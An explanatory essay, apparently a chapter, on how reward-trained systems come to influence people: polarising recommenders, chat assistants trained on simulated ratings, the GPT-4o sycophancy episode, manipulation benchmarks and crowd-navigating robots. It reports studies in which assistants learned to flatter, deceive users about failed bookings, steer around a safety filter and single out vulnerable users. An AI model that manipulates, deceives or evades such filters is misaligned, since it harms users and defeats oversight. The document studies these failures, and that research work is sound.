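Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up reward, has mixed effects. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many messages and leaves less time for influence to increase reward. But it also leaves out delayed harms, such as the student's bad mark. Their example is clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommender less. They also prove that in a simple class of cases, where one action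 changes a person permanently, making the change always earns more total reward over a long enough horizon if it raises the average reward above anything the agent could earn without it.

### Recommenders that changed their users

Researchers raised this problem earlier with recommender systems, which choose articles, videos or products for people and usually count clicks as reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, although Alice is more likely than Bob to read an article about federal politics. The students' hidden interests are part of the transition function, and what they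 read can change those interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender changes people's interests or opinions to get more clicks later. Their test is whether the same learning process would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. User tampering leaves the reward function intact, since a click is worth the same throughout, so several proposed remedies for agents that interfere with their reward functions don't apply.

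In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learns by Q-learning, and its state contains only counts of what it has shown and what the user has clicked.

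With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, and after that mainly left-wing ones. This can increase total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing articles raise a strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing those seven instead of left-wing articles loses 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 expected clicks, but 15 later left-wing articles then bring in 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra. The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because it had no way to polarise them.

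Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation shows that Q-learning can find and use such an effect, but not how strong it is in real people. The polarising policy also gained little, since a simple rule that tried all three sources and then stayed with the most successful one earned about as many clicks. Even so, repeated training runs kept ending in the polarising policy.

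Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such changes before anyone deploys a recommender. They trained a network on records of past recommendations and choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new policy. To judge the result, they compared it with "safe" preferences, for example those that people would develop if they received random recommendations:

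D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ]

Here x_t describes the item the user chose, u_t their preferences under the recommender, and u_t^safe the preferences they would otherwise have had. D is large when people like what they get mainly because the recommender has changed their preferences.

In simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the first scored 35% worse than the second, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for unsafe shifts in preferences. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as a taste for jazz acquired from good recommendations.

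### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the same problem in chat assistants. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Another language model played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. A third model wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that none would repeat.

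In each round of training, the researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated assistant held new conversations for the next round. The method is model-free because KTO doesn't train the assistant to predict how users will respond, although the language model had already learned a great deal about people from text.

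| Conversation | What users rated highly | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about an error | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky | Later replies, if they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
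| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The assistant called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

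Each conversation about habits or politics consisted of a single rated reply. The assistant therefore learned to encourage gambling without any long-term plan to change the user, just as flattery wins in the first column of the essay table. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this result to a weakness in their training method and do not take it as evidence that long horizons are safe.

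### Finding the users who can be exploited

At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a high rating from them, while the others preferred sound advice. When just 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in them and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

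A short calculation shows why the rest of the users don't protect the minority. Suppose an encouraging reply gains g in rating with a gameable user and loses l with anyone else. If the assistant can't tell users apart, and a share q of them are gameable, encouraging everybody changes the average rating by

q g − (1 − q) l

With q = 0.02 and g = l, this is −0.96g, so encouragement is a bad policy. But if the assistant has a clue about the user, encouragement raises its expected rating whenever the probability that this user is gameable exceeds l/(g + l), here one half. Starting from 2%, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the probability that far. With such a clue, training can raise average ratings by teaching the assistant to encourage only the users who show it.

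The assistant's notes on gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy, so they tried other clues in a population where half the users were gameable. In one version, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the assistant more careful at first. In another version, every opening message could have come from either kind of user, so the assistant had to work out which kind it was talking to during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

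The user's vulnerability helps to predict reward, unlike the fear of the person at the doorway, so the assistant learns to recognise it. The assistant represents the user in more detail than the doorway robot represents that person, and it uses the detail against the user.

### Safety data and filters

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into every round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

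The other approach was to have a second language model read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions tested was best overall. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which earned good ratings and got past the filter. The filter model's input included the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception.

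The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. It missed much of the subtle steering in the booking and advice conversations. In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, it removed most of the bad examples, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. Scores on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language often barely changed after training. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the assistant still encouraged harmful habits. A test of ordinary questions rarely contains the cues that trigger the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training situations.

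The researchers also asked a trained assistant to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The training had not included written reasoning, so the rewards had changed the explanations indirectly. But earlier research has found that such explanations don't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they are poor evidence of an intention to manipulate.

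### How much simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take the risky action have a good experience. They wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but their simulated minority was unusually consistent. Real users press the buttons rarely and for many reasons, which would make the pattern harder to learn.

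In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach models to mislead real people about factual and programming questions. The people misled were annotators, who are usually paid to judge replies for RLHF. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model normally knows nothing about the individual who will judge its reply.

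Training with simulated users can also make assistants more helpful. Suppose a user asks for "a short summary" without saying who will read it. If the assistant guesses the reader, it is right half the time, and its summary scores 8 when the guess is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 5. If it asks who the reader is, the question scores only 3, but the summary that follows scores 8. Training that scores one reply at a time favours guessing, while training that scores the finished summary favours asking.

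*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. It simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply and rewards the reply for its later results, including how well the finished work meets a goal given to the simulated user. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the user's approval alone, and the method encourages assistants to ask what people want. The method resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' plan for chat assistants, and it suggests that the problems in the experiments on ratings came more from the reward than from the use of simulated people.

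### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

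For example, suppose an honest reply scores 7 on the main signal and 6 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. The honest reply has the higher combined score if the main signal gets more than half the weight, and the flattering reply does if it gets less. A modest change in the weights across the halfway point would therefore reverse which reply the model learns to prefer, even though both signals stayed the same.

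OpenAI called this an early assessment, and "may have played a part" leaves open how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It's also unclear how new the use of ratings in training was. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first post on the subject, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it generally teaches its models, while the second post describes an additional reward signal in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

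Before a release, OpenAI also tests a promising model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Such a trial is better at revealing that people dislike a model than that they like it for the wrong reasons, because it relies on the same kind of reaction as the new reward. Expert testers had reported concerns about the model's behaviour, and according to Futurism the company ignored these concerns.

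In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. For the student with ten essays, flattery would lose its advantage because the bad mark would count. But training on long-term satisfaction would also favour making the student dependent, unless the satisfaction measure distinguished a student who is learning from one who has stopped trusting their own judgement.

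### Manipulation in models from 2026

Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so they could attribute the change in its behaviour to that training. Tests of finished models usually can't show which stage of training caused a behaviour, because it may come from the text the model was first trained on, from any later stage or from the instructions in the test.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six leading language models. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or arranging information in a way that undermines an informed decision. In one task, the model sold a product with known defects and answered a buyer's questions. In another, it sorted a user's inbox under hidden instructions that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers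 varied the reward on offer, how useful manipulation would be, and the instructions, which ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission.

The models' ranking on manipulation changed from task to task. Across pairs of the first five tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relation. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

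A model's instructions and incentives had the largest effect in tasks where it could mislead others about its own future actions, while the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most in tasks where it could distort facts. The researchers later added the inbox task to test this pattern, and the results fitted it. Claude suppressed almost no messages under any instructions, but four of the other five models exceeded a suppression rate of 0.25 when the instructions permitted manipulation.

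These rates measure what prompts can bring out in models that companies have already trained. They don't show that training on user ratings caused the models to manipulate, and the models playing the seller and the inbox sorter had been assigned those roles and deliberately put under pressure. An assistant trained on ratings could still treat one kind of user badly, as the assistant with 2% gameable users did, even if it behaved well in all six tasks.

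### Which version of the user to satisfy

Better measurement of what users want would not settle what an assistant should do if the conversation changes what they want. The assistance games in the Minecraft study avoid this problem by keeping the person's goal, θ, fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let it change. In their version of a Markov decision process, the transition function gives the next θ as well as the next state:

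P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

θ now covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would object at first and rate this −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further conspiracy theories +100. Suppose the system shows them to him three times, and that leaving him alone is worth 0.

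| Whose preferences count | Value of showing Bob conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to the first standard, because they collect each click as it happens. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the third, since people judge a reply after reading it. Both standards favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

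A user's original preferences can also be a poor guide, even though they seem like the right ones in Bob's case. Another user, Charlie, may begin therapy with a chatbot while still approving of his unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot serves the preferences he started with, it will encourage those habits and resist the change he needs. The numbers in Bob's table could equally describe somebody who hates running the first time and then loves it, so the mathematics doesn't determine which change is legitimate.

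Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or makes the system too cautious. One of the cautious ones accepts a policy π only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward evaluated under θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The original Bob rejects the conspiracy theories, so by his judgment only doing nothing satisfies the rule. In teaching or therapy, where the purpose is to change somebody, the rule could block help because the person's least reasonable self would reject it.

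They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A friend might remind her of what she said and let her decide. Training an assistant on her rating from that evening would give it little incentive to remind her.

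## Moving among people who are not part of the task

People walking past a delivery robot give it no commands, ratings or corrections, and they share no reward with it. By contrast, a chat user can press thumbs-down, and a Minecraft player can break a misplaced block. Bystanders usually affect the robot's learning only by being in the way, so what it learns about them depends almost entirely on whether it expects them to make room.

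### The freezing robot

A common way to steer a robot through a crowd is to predict where each person will walk and plan a path that avoids all those places. In a dense crowd there may be no such path, so the robot stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Trautman and Krause addressed it in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

Suppose three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each takes up 0.5 metres, and even spacing leaves four gaps of 0.625 metres. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, so it fits. But a planner that cannot predict exactly where people will be adds a safety margin. With 0.1 metres on each side of each person, the widest gaps, those beside the walls, are only 0.525 metres, and the robot stops.

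Better prediction doesn't solve the problem. In a corridor 3.6 metres wide, the gaps are only 0.525 metres even if the planner knows everybody's path exactly. People would normally move a few centimetres to let the robot through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier arguments that robots freeze even with perfect predictions of individuals, unless the planner also models how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

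Assuming that people will react to a robot can lead to collisions when they don't. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) describes a planner that makes this assumption about pedestrians. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) tested the planner in a simulated crowd in *Learning When to Adapt*. It reached its goal in 86.8% of runs when the pedestrians took account of the robot, but in only 23.0% when they ignored it, and most of the failures were collisions.

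### Learning to cross a crowd from reward

A model-free robot doesn't have to find a path that looks safe on every prediction. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one with PPO in a simulated crowd. Its state contained its own position, velocity and goal and the position of each person. It did not know the rules by which people moved. Its reward at each step was

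- −20 if it hit somebody
- 2.5(d − 0.25) if d, the gap to the nearest person, was less than 0.25 metres
- 10 if it reached its goal
- otherwise, 2 for each metre it had gained towards the goal

A robot that stands still with nobody close to it receives no reward. One that crosses 6 metres to its goal receives about 12 for progress and 10 for arriving. If p is the probability of reaching the goal without a collision, the expected reward for setting off is 22p − 20(1 − p), ignoring discounting, the penalty for closeness and any progress before a collision. This is positive when p exceeds 0.48. Training therefore favours moving over freezing even when the robot still collides in half of its runs, and the robot can then learn to collide less.

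In tests with 20 people, some of them standing in groups, the learned policy took 15.5 seconds on average in its successful runs. A robot using optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a rule that gives everyone part of the responsibility for avoiding a collision, took 19.7 seconds. ORCA often ran out of time, especially as the crowd grew. Three other learning methods had the same problem, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that those methods first learned to imitate ORCA.

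### Simulated people who always make room

A robot trained in simulation learns about people only from simulated people. If they all get out of its way, it loses no reward by driving straight at them. As in the doorway example, no collision penalty changes that, because no collisions occur.

Liu and colleagues therefore hid their robot from the simulated pedestrians, who avoided each other but did not react to the robot. They feared that it would otherwise learn an "extremely aggressive policy in which the robot forces all humans to yield". Hiding the robot also changes what it does at the doorway. If the person never steps back, pushing on is worth −20, so the robot waits.

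Hiding the robot from the simulated people has become common practice. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) and *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) give the same reason for it, and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives a similar one. The earlier *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested robots both hidden and visible, using the hidden setting as a clean test of how well a robot reasons about people and describing the visible one as more realistic.

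In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained robots in both kinds of crowd and tested each robot in both. The table shows how often the robots reached their goals.

| Simulated people in training | Tested with people who ignore the robot | Tested with people who avoid the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot | 96.93% | 99.92% |
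| Avoid the robot | 50.48% | 99.07% |

The robots trained with people who avoided them collided in nearly half of their runs when people stopped avoiding them. A developer who tested them only with the kind of people they had trained with would have seen a 99% success rate and missed the problem. Yao and colleagues point out that real pedestrians sometimes ignore a robot, for example while looking at a phone.

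Hiding the robot from people during training makes it slower than it needs to be, because it takes detours around people who would have let it through. Santjoko and colleagues repeated the comparison with a system based on Yao and colleagues' and found the same pattern of collisions. When everyone made room, both robots succeeded in at least 99% of runs, but the one hidden during training travelled 16.19 metres on average, about 50% farther than the other's 10.66 metres.

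Liu and colleagues also point out that researchers can hardly measure a robot's social awareness if the robot has no effect on how people move. A simulated pedestrian who can't see the robot can't be startled by it or step off the pavement to avoid it. Yao and colleagues measure politeness partly by how often the robot enters places where people are about to walk. This works when people ignore the robot, but if somebody swerves in time, their actual path avoids the robot and the measure may record no intrusion.

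A robot trained while hidden from people therefore learns not to depend on them giving way. But the reward still doesn't account for the inconvenience of stepping aside, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid causing it.

### Estimating who will react

Santjoko and colleagues tried to get the shorter paths without the collisions. They first trained a cautious policy with pedestrians who ignored the robot and froze its parameters, θ₀. They then learned an adjustment, Δθ, in crowds that reacted to it. While the robot drives, a number κ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the adjustment it uses:

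θ = θ₀ + κΔθ

A separate network uses each person's movement to estimate the probability that they are reacting to the robot. κ is a weighted average of these probabilities, with more weight on people who are close and ahead. For people straight ahead, the weight is 1 − d/5, where d is the distance in metres. Suppose two people are straight ahead, one 1 metre away with a probability of 0.1 and the other 4 metres away with a probability of 0.9. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so κ is 0.26 and the robot stays mostly cautious.

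Averaged over five kinds of simulated crowd, the robot's paths were 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's, but its success rate was lower, at 96.05% against 98.35%. The added risk is clearer in the three crowds that contained both kinds of pedestrian, where the robot collided in 4.85% of runs and the cautious policy in 1.79%. This is partly because the network's estimates of whether people were reacting were right only 85% of the time. In crowds where nobody reacted, it still classified people as reacting in 12.6% of cases.

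The network also estimates only whether someone will change their path, so this robot would take the more direct route past both the frightened person at the doorway and the willing one.

Tests among real people are few and small. Santjoko and colleagues used virtual pedestrians in their measured trials with a real robot. The adaptive robot succeeded in all 30 runs, and the one trained with people who made room succeeded in 23. Real people took part only in demonstrations. The researchers told each person either to keep walking or to yield, and told the robot who would do which. Yao and colleagues drove their robot through crowds on an outdoor terrace and describe several successful runs without giving counts, and Liu and colleagues offer a video.

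Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) also tested their method, *Frozone*, on real robots indoors. It combines a learned collision-avoidance policy with an explicit calculation of the areas where the robot might freeze or obstruct people, and steers the robot around those areas. They report over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios.

*Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation* (2024) argues for learning in place with a real robot, because surveillance recordings show how people move around each other, and people are unlikely to treat a robot the same way. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) notes that real people don't deviate from their paths at random, so adding random noise to simulated pedestrians doesn't make them realistic.

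### Learning to drive without human data

The strongest evidence that a model-free learner can manage without any data on people comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy with PPO in a simulator called Gigaflow. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimated the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 for the full run.

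Up to 150 road users, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, share each simulated world, and the same neural network controls them all. Each is rewarded for reaching its destination, staying centred in and aligned with its lane, and avoiding collisions. It is penalised for running red lights or stop signs and for moving abruptly.

The weights on these terms vary randomly between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each road user knows only its own weights.

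This variety may be why the policy didn't learn to force everyone aside. Even the doorway robot learns to wait if more than one person in ten keeps walking and it can't tell which ones will. Self-play in Overcooked lacked this variety. The driving reward also includes some conventions, such as keeping to a lane, while the cooks had to invent their own.

Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that their policy was at fault and could have avoided it in five cases. Most of the others happened because a car controlled by the benchmark drove into the policy's car or because the scenario began with a collision already under way. In long simulated drives, the policy averaged more than 3 million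 kilometres between incidents.

For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States. The two figures measure different things, because the same policy controlled all the simulated traffic in the long drives and none of it was human.

The benchmarks do not contain people who react either. Two of them start from recordings of real traffic, but the other vehicles are controlled by variants of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In Waymax these vehicles follow the paths that human drivers took. In CARLA they obey hand-written rules. Some of the pedestrians did not react to the car, and in nuPlan four collisions happened when such pedestrians walked into it. The results are good evidence that self-play can produce a driver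 that copes with unfamiliar traffic, but we can't tell from them how people would respond to that driver over time.

Gigaflow's pedestrians are a weak substitute for people on foot. According to *SHRED* (2026), pedestrians, cyclists and cars in Gigaflow all move by the same bicycle-like steering model, so a pedestrian can't sidestep. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. *TerraZero* (2026) also notes the shared steering model and adds that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps.

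The result has also been hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on the CARLA tests, while Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99. A gap is unsurprising, because the Tartu policies had about a tenth as many parameters and at most 630 years of experience.

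One of the two policies collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's, but it ran many red lights. In most of the cases that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which CARLA counts as a violation and their simulator did not. In 16% of the inspected cases, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get past the light. Their simulator did not penalize this because its stop line covered only the car's own lane.

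### Pulling self-play towards human driving

A driver can avoid collisions and still be hard to share a road with. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses this by adding a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play. In general form, such methods maximise

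J(π) − λD(π, π_human)

J is the expected reward in self-play, π_human is a policy that imitates recorded drivers, and D measures how far the learned policy departs from π_human. Training is plain self-play when λ = 0, while a large λ produces an imitator that can do little beyond what the recordings contain. *TerraZero* raises this objection to the 2024 method.

Very little human data may be enough. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines roughly 60 years of simulated driving with 30 minutes of human driving, 0.04% of the data set it came from. The resulting driving policy coordinated better with human proxies, programs that stand in for human drivers. With the human data, the car waited for other cars to pass when it might otherwise have threaded through narrow gaps between them.

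That is a better test than counting collisions, since the car that squeezes through may never hit anybody. But a proxy reproduces only what drivers do, and the people they annoyed or frightened had no input into the score. Human data reflects other people's interests indirectly, to the extent that the recorded drivers were considerate. If those drivers often cut in front of cyclists, the penalty D discourages the car from driving more considerately.

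### Trial and error near people

All these robots and cars learned in simulation because they needed too much practice to learn among real people. Yao and colleagues trained for 20 million steps. At four decisions a second, that would take 58 days of continuous driving through a dense crowd, and the early driving would be almost random.

The risk continues after the robot has found a good policy. Suppose the doorway robot has learned to wait but still takes a random action at one doorway in ten to keep its estimates up to date. Half of those actions are pushes, and one push in 20 ends in a collision, so the robot hits somebody at about one doorway in 400.

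*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of robots that learn with people, also describes milder problems. Long training sessions tire and bore people and wear out the hardware. Simulation avoids these problems, but it requires replacing the people with a model that predicts their behavior, which moves the problem of understanding them from the robot to whoever writes the simulator.

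Another protection is to set an explicit limit on harm, an approach called constrained reinforcement learning. The designers define a cost C for each step, separate from the reward R, and the agent has to solve

maximise E[ Σₜ Rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ Cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the most cost the designers will accept in an average run. During training, a multiplier λ acts as the price of cost. It rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below, and the agent learns from its reward minus λ times the cost.

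Suppose the limit is an average of 0.01 collisions per doorway. Pushing causes 0.05 collisions on average, so the robot may push at one doorway in five. Pushing and waiting are equally good when the extra penalty per collision, λ, is 30, because 8.5 − 0.05 × 30 = 7. Adding this to the original penalty of 20 gives 50, the figure that the engineer in the first section had to work out by hand. With the limit in place, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and training finds the penalty.

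But the condition limits only the average of C. If everybody always steps back, there are no collisions and C is zero, so the robot pushes at every doorway and stays within its limit. If each step back also adds 1 to C, the same limit allows one push in a hundred. Somebody still has to think of including step backs, because a harm that appears in neither R nor C has no effect on the solution, however strict the limit.

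In Yao and colleagues' robot, the cost is how far it intrudes into zones around people. One zone surrounds each person's present position and others surround the places where a prediction puts them next. The size of the predicted zones depends on how wrong recent predictions have been:

δ ← δ − η(0.1 − e)

Here δ is the margin, η is a step size, and e is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1, a miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 1, so the margin settles where it covers about nine errors in ten. Santjoko and colleagues point out that a person who steps aside for the robot also departs from the prediction, so the margin may grow just when the path has cleared.

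The constraint made a large difference. When the simulated people walked in groups, which they had not done in training, a plain PPO robot succeeded in 71% of runs. The same robot with the margins among its inputs succeeded in 83%, and with the constraint as well in 94%. Changing the limit trades speed against safety:

| Cost limit | Runs with a collision | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.5 s |
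| 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.6 s |
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 13.0 s |

Even under the strictest limit, the robot collides in about one run in 36 when it moves through a dense crowd that doesn't react to it. The limit doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single run.

A safety filter works on each action instead. It checks what the policy is about to do and replaces any action that breaks a rule. One way to write the rule is a control barrier function, h, which is positive as long as the situation is safe. Yao and colleagues contrast this with their own method, since it limits how fast h may fall at each moment and not a total over the run:

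dh/dt ≥ −kh

For a robot arm, let h be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres, and let k be 1 per second. The distance may then shrink at a rate of at most kh, which is 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away and 0.1 metres per second when the person is 0.6 metres away. At 0.5 metres, the arm must stop approaching.

This is a much firmer guarantee than an average, as long as the sensors detect the person and the arm can move away fast enough. But it too covers only what h describes. If the person backs away as the arm advances, the distance doesn't shrink, and the filter lets the arm drive them into a corner. A filter that operates during training is also an override, so what the robot learns depends on which action the software records, as with the nurse's remote control.

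### Counting what happens to others

Instead of listing harms, designers can try to include other people's prospects in the agent's reward. *Be Considerate* (2021) takes this approach, adding the effect on others' expected future returns to the agent's own reward. A simple version scores a whole task as

G + β Σᵢ Vᵢ(s_end)

G is the robot's own return, and s_end is the state of the world when the robot finishes. Vᵢ(s_end) is the return that person i can expect from then on, and β sets how much other people's returns count.

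Giving other people's losses a weight β in the robot's objective covers even people the robot never meets. Suppose it can save 2 points by leaving a trolley across a corridor, and ten people will later lose 0.5 points each getting past. The robot can't learn about these losses from its own experience, because it has gone by the time the people arrive. But if β is above 0.4, their combined loss of 5 points, multiplied by β, outweighs the robot's gain, so it moves the trolley without needing a specific rule about trolleys.

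Somebody has to supply Vᵢ, which means knowing who will come along the corridor, what they will do there and how much each outcome matters to them. If one of the ten uses a wheelchair and can't get past, that person might lose 20 instead of 0.5, and a robot that assumed all ten had average mobility would badly underestimate the harm.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) doesn't assume that others' reward functions are known. Its agent assumes that others receive some of the same kinds of reward it does. This can work for harms that the agent and the bystander share, such as being hit, but it fails where the two differ. For example, a robot small enough to roll under the trolley would treat the trolley as no obstacle to anyone.
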